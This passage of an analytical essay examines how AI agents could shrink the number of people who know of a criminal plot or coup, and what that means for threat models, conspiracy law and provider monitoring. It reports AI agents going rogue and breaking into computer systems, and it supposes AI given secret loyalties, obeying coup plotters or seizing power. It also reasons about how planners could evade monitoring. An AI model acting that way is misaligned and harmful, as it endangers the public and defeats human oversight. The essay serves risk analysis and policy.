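In July 2024, courier parcels caught fire in Leipzig, in Birmingham and near Warsaw. Lithuanian prosecutors, who blamed Russian military intelligence, said that three of four parcels had ignited and the fourth had failed. By September 2025 they had identified 15 suspects, nearly four for each parcel, so hiring people for small jobs evidently doesn't keep the number of potential witnesses down.

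We can't infer from these cases how often such recruits fail or get caught, because people who take the money and do nothing rarely end up in court, and neither do people who succeed without anyone suspecting sabotage. Many of the recruits knew they were committing a crime, even if they didn't know for whom, so they resemble careless accomplices more than Krook's innocent taskers.

The sabotage is probably a poor model for the warehouse planner for another reason. An intelligence officer in Moscow can lose every recruit without being arrested himself, so he can tolerate people who film themselves, act too early or confess, as long as some of the attacks work. A planner who lives in the same city as her taskers can't tolerate such mistakes, because any one of them could lead the police to her.

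### When the substitutes are safer

A company's reporting threshold can affect a planner's risk of exposure as much as adding accomplices does. In an invented example, a provider notices 30% of the year-long violent plots whose planners use its agents. If it reports half of those, a planner has a 15% chance of exposure. This is a hazard of about 0.16, less than two accomplices would add at h = 0.1. If it reports 90% of them, the chance rises to 27% and the hazard to about 0.31, slightly more than three accomplices would add.

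Taskers don't fit the earlier formula as it stands, because each one adds risk around a single job instead of throughout the plot. If a planner hires m taskers, each with a small chance q of exposing her, replacing k accomplices with them and some agents is worthwhile when

a·t + m·q < k·h·t

where t is again the length of the plot in years. Suppose four taskers and an agent with a = 0.1 replace four accomplices with h = 0.1. In a plot that lasts a year, the substitutes are safer if q is below 7.5%. In a plot that lasts a month, q has to be below about 0.6%. Strangers are most useful in long plots, because an accomplice knows the secret for months and a tasker is involved for an evening. If the planner can wait until the last week to recruit her accomplices, she gets much of the same benefit without hiring anyone. And if she has to hire new strangers for every rehearsal and delivery, m rises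 and the advantage shrinks.

Agents and hired strangers are most likely to reduce exposure when the people they replace are unreliable or closely watched, the plot is long, the work looks ordinary and few physical jobs remain. Fraud fits this description better than violence does. These substitutes are most likely to increase exposure when a planner has a few loyal friends but, instead of relying on them, discusses an attack with a hosted model whose provider monitors its use, or hires many strangers at short notice.

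The harm from exposure also depends on whether the planner cares what happens after the crime. The formula counts any exposure as a failure, but an attacker who expects to die has little to fear from a log that the police read only after the attack. Later exposure still matters to a thief, who wants to stay free and spend the money. If the warehouse planner replaces her bookkeeper and the man who knows buyers with an agent, it is unlikely to give her away before the theft, because nothing she asks it to do sounds violent. But if the police later suspect her for some other reason, they may find more orderly accounts than a bookkeeper would have left.

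## What this changes in models of catastrophic misuse

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route, with what resources and against what obstacles. Analysts who model catastrophic misuse of AI usually start with a person or a small team and ask whether AI could supply the skill they lack. They seldom ask how many people would have to know about the plot, although that number affects both whether it can start and whether it stays hidden.

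### How developers and governments describe attackers

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its models become dangerously capable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, examined twelve of these, as they stood on 21 April 2026, for descriptions of attackers. Most of the descriptions concern skill. OpenAI's framework refers to novices with a basic technical background, Microsoft's to people with PhD-level expertise and Amazon's to "a moderately skilled actor". The coding company Magic gives the most specific description, of someone as able as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power. Four of the twelve frameworks don't describe attackers.

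Some of the frameworks hint at numbers. Anthropic's mentions "individual users and relatively small teams" and Meta's mentions "small cells", but neither defines small.

Some laws on advanced AI set their thresholds by the amount of harm, so one person and a group of ten who cause the same harm meet the same threshold. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper says these thresholds include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

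Categories that do include group size exist. The RAND Corporation's five tiers of attackers who might steal an AI model take headcount into account. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sorts potential biological attackers using criteria from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

| Category | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1 to 5, with at most an undergraduate degree | $10,000 to $1 million |
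| Highly skilled individuals | 1 to 5, with relevant PhDs | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, possibly linked to a state | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team, probably linked to a state | $100 million to $10 billion |

Below the table's first two rows, people and money increase together, as they usually have in real programmes, but AI agents could change that. The table has no row for one person with $50,000 whose software does the work of thirty specialists, and that person would be much harder to find than the specialists.

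Other critics think developers worry about the wrong attackers or attacks. An opinion article in TIME argues that developers' focus on individuals leaves threats from states and terrorist groups too little examined, and that tests about pandemic viruses are a poor guide to chemical weapons. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) calls on AI companies to take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

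### What the tests measure

Developers test for dangerous capabilities in three main ways. Automated tests score the model by itself, experts probe it for dangerous behaviour, and uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Zhang describes an uplift trial from March 2026 in which novices with AI answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Both that trial and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit, measured what AI adds to one person's performance.

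An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a threshold at significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training, because this could "greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause such harm. This rationale concerns the number of people who could carry out an attack rather than the number each attack would need.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known types and CB-2 for new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*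 by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

The CB-2 threshold comes closest to measuring whether AI can replace accomplices. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic's tests for it focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work. A model that replaces an expert removes somebody who would have known about the plot. But the threshold assumes a well-resourced team, so whether a model reaches it doesn't show how small a team could be.

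Researchers could test this directly by giving teams of different sizes the same long, harmless project, with and without agents. If two people with agents did as well as eight without them, the agents would have replaced six people. They should also record how much each member needed to know, because a member who sees only one piece of the work can expose less of it.

### Counting the people who know

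A better threat model would include the number of knowing participants as a separate variable. Zhang proposes something similar, "organizational capacity", as one of six attributes that testers should specify, along with technical sophistication, prior knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. Capacity and headcount used to be almost the same thing, but a planner with AI agents may have a great deal of capacity with very few people.

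A model should separate how the number of participants affects a planner's ability to begin a plot, the risk of detection, and the chance of success. A planner who needs nine accomplices and can find only four can't begin. Each accomplice may expose the plot, but accomplices also bring practical skill and notice mistakes. A planner who needs fewer people can therefore begin more easily and is less likely to be detected, but may be less likely to succeed.

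A simple formula combines them:

expected successes = willing people × share able to try × share not stopped × chance of success

Suppose that 1,000 people are willing to attempt a catastrophic attack over some period. All the figures here are invented:

| Scenario | Share able to try | Share not stopped | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
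| Wider ability only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Better concealment only | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Both, but attackers are less competent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

With both changes, the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 4, a twentyfold increase. Wider ability accounts for a factor of ten and better concealment for a factor of two. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 98%. If the new attackers are only a fifth as competent, the expected number falls to 0.8, still four times the original. The chance of success per attempt would have to drop to 0.5% to cancel the increase.

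Wider ability matters more here partly because it has more room to grow. If 20% of attempts already escape interdiction, perfect concealment can increase that share only fivefold, while the share able to try could in principle grow a hundredfold. Organisations that can already mount an attack, such as a state agency or a rich cult, gain little from wider ability, so any benefit they get from agents has to come from better concealment or a better chance of success.

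The second and third factors both depend on headcount, and the effect on recruitment may be larger than the effect on exposure. Among planners who need four accomplices and have an even chance of finding each, only about 6% could assemble a team. If agents did the work of three of the accomplices, 50% could, or eight times as many. With the earlier rates of h = 0.1 per person and a = 0.1 for the agents, the chance of staying hidden for a year would rise only from 61% to 74%.

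That eightfold gain assumes that finding one accomplice is independent of finding another, which is doubtful. If half of all planners could recruit as many people as they liked and the other half could recruit nobody, 50% would be able to try whether a plan needed one accomplice or several. Agents would then raise that share only if they replaced every accomplice.

The formula also leaves out severity. Kempkey and colleagues split the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity of each attack. Four attacks that each kill 60 people do less harm than one that kills a million, so a count of expected successes is useful only for attacks of a similar size.

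### A biological attack

Righetti built a similar model of an individual or a group of up to five causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of education by the shares who could make a virus, would avoid being stopped, and would try, then by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic.

In the scenario with AI, models coach people through laboratory work and help them plan, which raises the number of people able to make a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. More of the people without specialist training also try to make one. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

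The model assumes that the same share of attempts is caught or stopped with and without AI, even though the planning help includes advice on avoiding detection. All of the increase therefore comes from more people being able and inclined to try. This agrees with the invented example only because of that assumption. If AI also raised the share that escapes detection by half, the yearly chance would be about 1.5% instead of 1%.

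The scenario treats a person working alone and a group of five as the same kind of attacker, but at h = 0.1, one person has a 10% chance of exposure in a year and a group of five has a 39% chance. Righetti excludes Aum Shinrikyo because more than five of its members worked on weapons. If agents let five people do work that took Aum a much larger team, a group with Aum's ambitions could fit this category, which now consists mostly of people with few resources.

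The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti puts the yearly chance with AI between 0.15% and 13%. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work put the typical increase at 0.1% to 0.6%. If AI can't teach hands-on skill, a lone planner with excellent software may fail in private, and needing fewer accomplices will matter very little.

### A large cyberattack

Agents can already do most of the work of an intrusion, so the number of people needed has probably fallen more than for any other kind of attack considered here. The attacker also doesn't need to visit the target or buy anything that might make a seller suspicious.

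A failed cyberattack often doesn't lead to an arrest either, so the same person can try again. The formula above counts one attempt for each able person, which is reasonable for an attack that ends in death or prison but could be badly wrong for cyberattacks. An attacker with a 2% chance against any one target has a 64% chance of at least one success against fifty, if the attempts are independent. A low chance of success per attempt is therefore less reassuring than for a biological attack.

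A successful intrusion is still far from a catastrophe. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses an *Axios* report that AI companies expect a major AI disaster within six to twelve months and are rehearsing for it. According to the report, the disaster would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, considers this a thirty-year-old pattern in which experts treat catastrophe as inevitable and the press treats their worry as evidence. After repeated false alarms, such predictions deserve little weight by themselves, but the older ones didn't involve software that can run an intrusion unaided.

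Some serious intrusions may have no human plotter. Pazzanese reports that in 2026, AI agents from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, went rogue and broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to companies and governments in Australia and the United States. A formula that starts with the number of willing people gives zero for such events, so anyone estimating the total risk of cyberattacks has to count them separately.

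### What the first major attack might look like

Casper is also an author of the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, published in October 2026, which examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about cyber, biological or chemical attacks. In his interview with Pazzanese, Casper said that the attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

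An attacker running an open-weight model on their own computer would face no provider monitoring, so *a* would be close to zero. A poorly safeguarded closed model might refuse just as rarely, but the provider could still have a record of what the attacker asked. The two routes give attackers similar ability but different chances of detection, so a threat model that considers only uplift would not distinguish them.

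Neither route implies that there will be few attackers. Antonia Juelich, who also co-wrote the pre-mortem, studied Boko Haram, a large armed movement that added AI to its existing organisation. The first major attack could come from a group like that, with many knowing participants and no need to hide most of them. An attack planned by one person would be stronger evidence that agents weaken the efficiency-security trade-off, provided that the same attack would previously have taken a team.

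### Seizure of power by insiders

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup are leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who fit none of the usual categories of attacker. Such people already have skill, money and authority, but they lack the consent of everyone else. Testing how much AI helps a novice is therefore almost no help in judging the danger they pose.

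Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could make much of this cooperation unnecessary. The danger is greatest if institutions replace staff with AI that is loyal only to their leader, if somebody gives the AI secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Under those conditions, a small group or even one person might seize power, including in an established democracy.

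Framing the problem as a trade-off between capacity and secrecy tends to blur the difference between two groups of people who can stop a coup. Some know about it in advance and may expose it. Many more learn of it only when somebody orders them to close a road or arrest a minister, and they can stop it by refusing. AI could shrink both groups, but the second is much larger and is the one that has historically been a check on coups.

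Suppose a coup needs twenty units to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty obey is 12%. Replacing fifteen of them with AI systems that always obey raises that chance to 59%. Real soldiers watch what others do, so one unit's refusal or loyalty may spread to others, and the true figures could be higher or lower.

Developers can train AI to refuse, but fifteen copies of one model will tend to refuse or obey together. In the example, if the model has a 50% chance of refusing, the plotters still have a 30% chance that everyone obeys, compared with the original 12%. They would be better off with human units only if the model's chance of refusing were above about 80%. An insider may also be able to test a model privately and retrain it if it refuses, whereas a general who sounds out a colonel risks being reported.

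Retraining a model is also risky for the plotters, because the engineers who give it secret loyalties know what they have done, and others may find the evidence later. Unless AI does that work as well, the plot still needs human accomplices, and these are experts who are hard to replace. Physical force also still requires people. The argument therefore applies mainly to future systems and to institutions that have already given them a great deal of authority.

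Another objection is that plotters may lose control of their own software. In an online discussion of the work by Davidson and colleagues, one participant argued that people attempting a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use humans to keep it in check, because most people would oppose the plan. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

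Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards, including that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In the example, if the fifteen AI units came from two providers whose models each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone obeyed would fall from 30% to 15%. That is close to the 12% chance when every unit was human.

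## What this changes for prevention and investigation

Coups fail when soldiers and officials refuse to take part. Smaller plots more often fail because somebody talks to the police, and the law gives accomplices strong reasons to talk. Informants, undercover officers, plea deals and conspiracy charges all depend on a second person, so they become less effective when a planner replaces accomplices with AI agents. Other tools, such as checks on dangerous purchases, work the same way however many people are involved.

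### How the law turns members into witnesses

Suppose the warehouse planner and the clerk agree to steal the laptops. Under American law they may be guilty of conspiracy at once, although some statutes require one of them to take a concrete step first, such as hiring a van. If they steal the laptops, prosecutors can charge them with both the theft and the conspiracy. Each is also liable for foreseeable crimes that the others commit to further the plan. The clerk can't escape liability just by staying at home on the night of the theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* explains that he has to make clear to the others that he is leaving or tell the authorities, and even then he remains guilty of the conspiracy itself.

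Critics have long called conspiracy law unnecessary and said that it gives prosecutors too much power. Katyal (2003), in *Conspiracy Theory*, defends it, arguing that the law punishes agreement because groups are more dangerous than individuals. Members can specialise and pool their resources, so a gang can rob a bank that one person couldn't. They also develop a shared identity, which makes them take more risks, stay loyal and act against their own interests.

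But members also have information the police need. According to Katyal, conspiracy law sets a high penalty for joining a group and lowers it for members who cooperate. A member facing years in prison for what others did has good reason to testify before the others do. In the Oklahoma City bombing case, the only direct evidence of how Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols had planned and prepared the attack came from an associate, Michael Fortier.

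Authorities have long offered leniency to criminals who inform on their accomplices. From about 1130, an accused person in England could plead guilty and name his accomplices. He went free if the court convicted them and was sentenced to death if it didn't. Later, magistrates promised not to prosecute a criminal who gave honest evidence, and gang members raced each other to accept. Some kept journals of their crimes to make their evidence more convincing.

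The law can weaken a group even if nobody defects, because fear of defection makes leaders watch their members and tell them less. Katyal counts this as a benefit.

The legal scholar Abraham Goldstein objected in 1959 that nobody had verified the claim that groups are especially dangerous. *Requiring Proof of Conspiratorial Dangerousness* explains that Katyal and Goldstein disagree because Katyal considers only criminal conspiracies, while Goldstein considered groups in general. It proposes requiring prosecutors to prove that a particular conspiracy was dangerous. *Abolish Conspiracy* goes further and disputes the whole argument that conspiracy charges deter criminal groups and break them up.

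Prosecutors often use conspiracy charges. Katyal reports that 20,132 of the 70,114 defendants in American federal courts in 1997, or 29%, faced one. If AI agents shrink criminal groups, prosecutors will have fewer accomplices to bargain with. Suppose each accomplice has a 20% chance of accepting a deal, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is 87% with nine accomplices, 36% with two, and zero if the offender works alone.

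Katyal also points out that conspirators have to communicate, so the police can intercept their messages, whereas a lone criminal doesn't face this risk. A lone planner who uses hosted software faces a similar risk, because the provider keeps logs.

### Why an agreement with software is not a conspiracy

American federal law defines a conspiracy as an agreement between two or more persons. *Federal Criminal Conspiracy* specifies "at least two autonomous persons", which is why someone who owns and completely controls a company can't conspire with it. An AI agent isn't a person in law, although it is often called autonomous because it can work without supervision. A planner who discusses a crime with an agent therefore hasn't made the agreement with another person that a conspiracy requires.

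An undercover officer doesn't count as the second person in a federal conspiracy case either, because the officer only pretends to agree. Some states instead take a "unilateral" view. According to Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, this view requires only one party to intend the crime, so a suspect can conspire with a police decoy. It still doesn't clearly cover software, since a decoy is a person.

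The same gap affects the law on accomplices. Sheppard, in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, argues that ChatGPT's answers to a man who later carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University would make it an accomplice to murder if it were a person. That conclusion may not follow, because an accomplice normally has to intend to help with the crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that help from AI doesn't change the user's own guilt, just as help from a human accomplice wouldn't.

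Legislators could extend conspiracy law to cover planning with software. Katyal's economic argument partly supports this, since an agent can give one person the benefits of specialisation. But software doesn't create loyalty to a group, and typing a plan into a chatbot shows much less commitment than persuading another person to join. Prosecutors also couldn't offer the software a lighter sentence in return for evidence. An extension would therefore copy the harshest part of conspiracy law without helping prosecutors get witnesses.

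Several other offences apply to people who act alone:

- **Attempt.** Saylor Academy's *End-of-Chapter Material*, from a criminal law textbook, explains that an attempt requires more than thoughts or mere preparation. Some courts ask how close the suspect came to finishing the crime, and others ask whether the suspect's actions could have had any other purpose.
- **Preparation.** Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism with the intention of committing it. The maximum sentence is life in prison.
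- **Material support.** American law forbids giving money, training, services or other help to a designated foreign terrorist organisation. It doesn't fit someone who plans an attack for no organisation at all.

These offences leave a gap for ordinary crime. If police find the warehouse planner's log a month before the theft and she has no accomplices, she has probably done too little to be guilty of an attempt, and the terrorism laws don't apply to her. If the clerk has agreed to open the gate, police can arrest them both for conspiracy. Conspiracy law stops applying only when the planner has no knowing accomplice, and a physical theft may always require one.

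### What relatives and friends can report

People close to a plotter can notice that something is wrong without being accomplices, and records of past plots show that the public has often supplied the first clue. Under British law, anyone with information they believe might help prevent a terrorist attack must tell the police unless they have a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence for failing to do so is ten years.

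Dexter Ingram, who led the US State Department's Office of Countering Violent Extremism, argues that such people matter more as plots become more solitary. His example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who drove to a storage site near Miami airport in September 2025, armed and in tactical gear. According to his father's lawsuit, which no court has decided, Gavalas believed that Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious and that a truck was bringing its robot body. No truck came, and he took his own life three days later. Google says that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm and that the chatbot repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

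Gavalas belonged to no organisation, received no money and posted nothing, so sanctions, financial controls and content removal couldn't have helped. Ingram concludes that only someone close to him could have noticed. But Ingram's list of tools omits the AI company, which had access to Gavalas's conversations.

The main gap is that relatives may not know what they are seeing or whom to call. A mother who fears that her son will go to prison may speak to a counsellor sooner than to the police. Ingram wants school counsellors to learn how quickly a person can deteriorate while talking to a chatbot, and wants families to know to keep the chat logs. He also criticises the US Department of Homeland Security for cutting $18.5 million in July 2025 from the centre that funds local prevention work. The department called the grants wasteful.

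### When AI companies have to tell the police

An AI company can learn of a plot that the plotter has told no person about. US law generally lets communications companies tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require them to. Companies must, however, report apparent child sexual abuse that they find. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026, compared with over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the following three months. The two kinds of report are very different, because software can match known abuse images far more easily than it can recognise an intention to kill.

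The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of something that suggests a crime threatening life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

Canada is considering rules written for chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes a duty to take emergency measures in a crisis. *Bill C-34*, a guide from the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, explains that companies would also have to describe any procedures for alerting the police to serious risks and publish how often they used them. But companies wouldn't have to search for harmful content, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a guide from the law firm Osler.

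*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a law that requires companies to report clear threats and has an independent body of experts judge difficult cases. Such a law might not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, where the danger wasn't clearly imminent, but the experts would have had no commercial interest in the outcome.

The best evidence that referrals can work is the Florida case, in which OpenAI's report led to an arrest and a guilty plea. Other companies have begun making referrals too. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic referred two conversations to the police within six weeks, although it has published no threshold for doing so. One of the conversations involved an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive.

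Two successes or two hundred referrals are not enough to judge how well the system works. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure. The company plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. To be useful, they would need to include how many accounts its software flagged, how many a person reviewed, and how many referrals turned out to involve a real danger.

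According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is also changing ChatGPT to give less detail about past mass attacks, answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and end some conversations that fixate on violence. These measures reduce the help a plotter gets, but OpenAI may no longer be able to monitor the plotter after it ends a conversation. Similarly, the main gap in provider monitoring is that no provider can see the chats of a plotter who runs an open-weight model privately.

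### Why most alarms would be false

Plotters are so rare among AI users that even a very accurate test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence, and its software flags 90% of the plotters and 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. These rates are invented, and real software may do much worse.

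Sending all these names to the police would be useless and unfair, so someone has to read the conversations first. If each takes 15 minutes, the work would keep about 15 full-time reviewers busy for a year. A large company can afford that. But if the software checked everyone again each month and made new mistakes each time, the company would need more than 170 reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the volume. Difficult cases also take longer. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson, says about a dozen employees reviewed the attacker's activity.

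Reviewers then need a threshold for telling the police. The table continues the invented example:

| Threshold | Share of flagged plotters reported | Share of flagged innocent users reported | Plotters reported | Innocent users reported | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0.05% | 360 | 50 | 88% |
| Low | 80% | 1% | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |

With a lower threshold, the company finds 360 more plotters but also reports 950 more innocent people, or between two and three for each extra plotter. Many people would accept that if it prevented 360 murders, but they might not if most of those plotters would have given up anyway, or if the police sent armed officers to every address. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after a report. A company can reasonably report people on weaker evidence if a trained crisis worker makes the first visit.

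Monitoring is much more accurate as a second check. Suppose relatives report 10,000 people, of whom 100 are plotters, and the police lawfully ask the company to run the same test on them. It would flag 90 plotters and about one innocent person. In practice it would flag more innocent people, because people who worry their families are also more likely to write disturbing things. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent people in this group, about 15% of the people flagged would be plotters, which is still far better than 1%.

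### The civil-liberties objection

Even if the second stage made no mistakes, strangers would still have read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people in the first. People tell chatbots about rage, shame and violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. If they know an employee may read their words and call the police, those who most need to talk may stop.

A mistaken report to the police can harm the person reported. OpenAI argued, in a statement Edelson quotes, that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. A visit could also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

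Penalties may make companies report too much. An Epoch Times article criticizes the Canadian bill for combining unclear duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company that fails to report a killer may face a fine and a lawsuit, while one that reports an innocent user will probably face neither, so companies will report whenever they are in doubt.

Constitutional protections may not apply when a company searches its own servers. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable searches by the state and requires a search law to intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). Because the company isn't the state, the police could receive information from it that they would have needed a warrant to collect themselves. Powers first used against murder may also spread to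 protest and petty crime. American prosecutors have used conspiracy charges against trade unions and political movements as well as gangsters. The most careful plotters can also move to models that nobody monitors, which leaves everyone else under surveillance.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that the duty to report could be limited to threats to life. The Charter's protection of free expression doesn't cover violence or threats of violence. A friend who heard the same plan could already tell the police, and few people would call that surveillance. Many plotters are also careless, so monitoring can save lives even if careful plotters avoid it.

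The comparison with a friend is the weakest part of this reply. A friend hears one person's secrets and usually knows whether that person is joking, whereas a company scans everyone and has only the text. Limits on the process answer the objection better. The law could require a human decision before any report, a warrant before the police receive a full chat history, and quick deletion of the records of anyone reviewers clear. It could also require companies to publish their mistaken referrals and pay compensation for reckless ones, so that over-reporting also had consequences for them.

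Those limits make a narrow duty to report clear threats defensible, but they don't justify requiring companies to search every conversation for signs of crime. American law takes a similar approach to child sexual abuse, where companies must report what they find but don't have to look for it.

### Checks on materials, money and hired work

Some preparations can attract attention even if nobody has heard of the plot. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 called for its revision. Britain's October 2024 guidance is voluntary. There is little public evidence on whether screening has stopped an attack, partly because so few people have tried to attempt one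 with ordered DNA. Screening's main gap is that a rule for publicly funded buyers doesn't bind everyone else.

Sellers of hazardous chemicals have a clearer duty. The European Union restricts public access to ingredients for explosives, and sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Such reports can expose someone with no accomplices. In 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Investigators found that he was planning a bombing, and in 2012 a court sentenced him to life in prison for attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. These controls don't help against attacks with a knife or a car.

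Payment checks cover more kinds of crime but are less precise. American banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. They file millions of reports a year, so investigators, like AI companies, have to deal with many false alarms. Many attacks also cost too little to stand out. Payment records are more useful for tracing a known suspect's purchases and for detecting fraud, where moving the money is part of the crime.

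Labour platforms are a newer concern. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* reports that jobs on RentAHuman include photographing places, delivering objects and inspecting sites. In the EU, a platform that hosts such listings must, like other hosting companies, report suspected threats to life. But it can report only jobs that look suspicious, and Krook worries about jobs that look harmless. Evidence on how well platforms spot these jobs is lacking.

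Platforms could at least verify the person behind each account and keep records of who paid for what. RSIS similarly proposes that social media companies link online identities to real people. It also proposes banning AI agents from contacting people uninvited, even for harmless purposes. The ban might hinder automated recruitment, but it would also stop an agent from asking a plumber for a quote. Verification is the better rule for hired work because it gives investigators a name without banning ordinary uses.

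### Fishman's proposals and open-weight models

Fishman wants Congress to state clearly that using AI for violence is a crime, instead of waiting for courts to decide. Under this proposal, deliberately fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) to facilitate violence would count as proof of premeditation. Doing so for a designated foreign terrorist organisation would count as material support. Using a model to target people for characteristics such as race or religion would allow hate crime charges and longer sentences.

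These laws would be useful in a world with fewer accomplices, because prosecutors could use what a person did to a model as evidence of intent. But they would mostly help after an arrest, and they wouldn't cover someone who downloads a model that another person has altered. Fishman also says the laws shouldn't make the original developers more liable. That matches the US Justice Department's position, quoted in Just Security, that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

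There is more disagreement about whether the law should treat open-weight releases differently. A developer can correct a hosted model, suspend a user or give the police a log. It can't do any of this once people run copies on their own computers, and it can't recall the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards. Ingram reports that in Tech Against Terrorism's tests, two open models without their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of terrorist requests.

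Opponents of special rules point out that open models let researchers examine how AI works and let small companies and private individuals use it without handing over their data. The same tests found that some open models were among the safest and that openness didn't explain which models did well. Strict rules in one country wouldn't stop releases in another or affect models that are already public. The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risks.

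Open releases should be treated differently mainly because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, and less because of the refusal rates compared in the tests. Developers should therefore assume that users will remove a powerful open model's safeguards, and test it on that basis before release. This wouldn't require banning open models, most of which are too weak to contribute much to catastrophic attacks. Fishman adds that companies hosting open models should watch for misuse, as the leading developers do. Ingram proposes tracking how altered versions circulate, much as governments track dangerous materials.

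### Which tools need a second person

The ranking runs from the tools that rely most on another person knowing of the plot to those that rely on it least.

| Rank | Tool | Who else has to know | If agents replace all the accomplices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy charges | Someone who agreed to the crime | Not available |
| 2 | Plea deals | Someone who took part and can testify | Not available |
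| 3 | Informants | Someone the planner trusts or asks for help | Much weaker |
| 4 | Undercover officers | An officer whom the planner takes for a helper | Weaker, since the planner needs less help |
| 5 | Reports by family and friends | Someone who sees warning signs, if not the plot | Still useful, unless the planner confides only in software |
| 6 | Duties on labour platforms | Nobody, but a tasker or the platform has to find a job odd | More important if strangers do the physical work |
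| 7 | Provider monitoring | Nobody, until a reviewer reads the log | More important, but only for hosted models |
| 8 | Payment checks and screening of DNA orders and hazardous materials | Nobody | Unchanged |

The tools at the bottom of the table each cover only some plots. For example, a person who commits fraud alone, using an open-weight model on a home computer, buys no dangerous materials, hires nobody and uses no AI provider. The police would have to rely on payment checks and complaints from victims.
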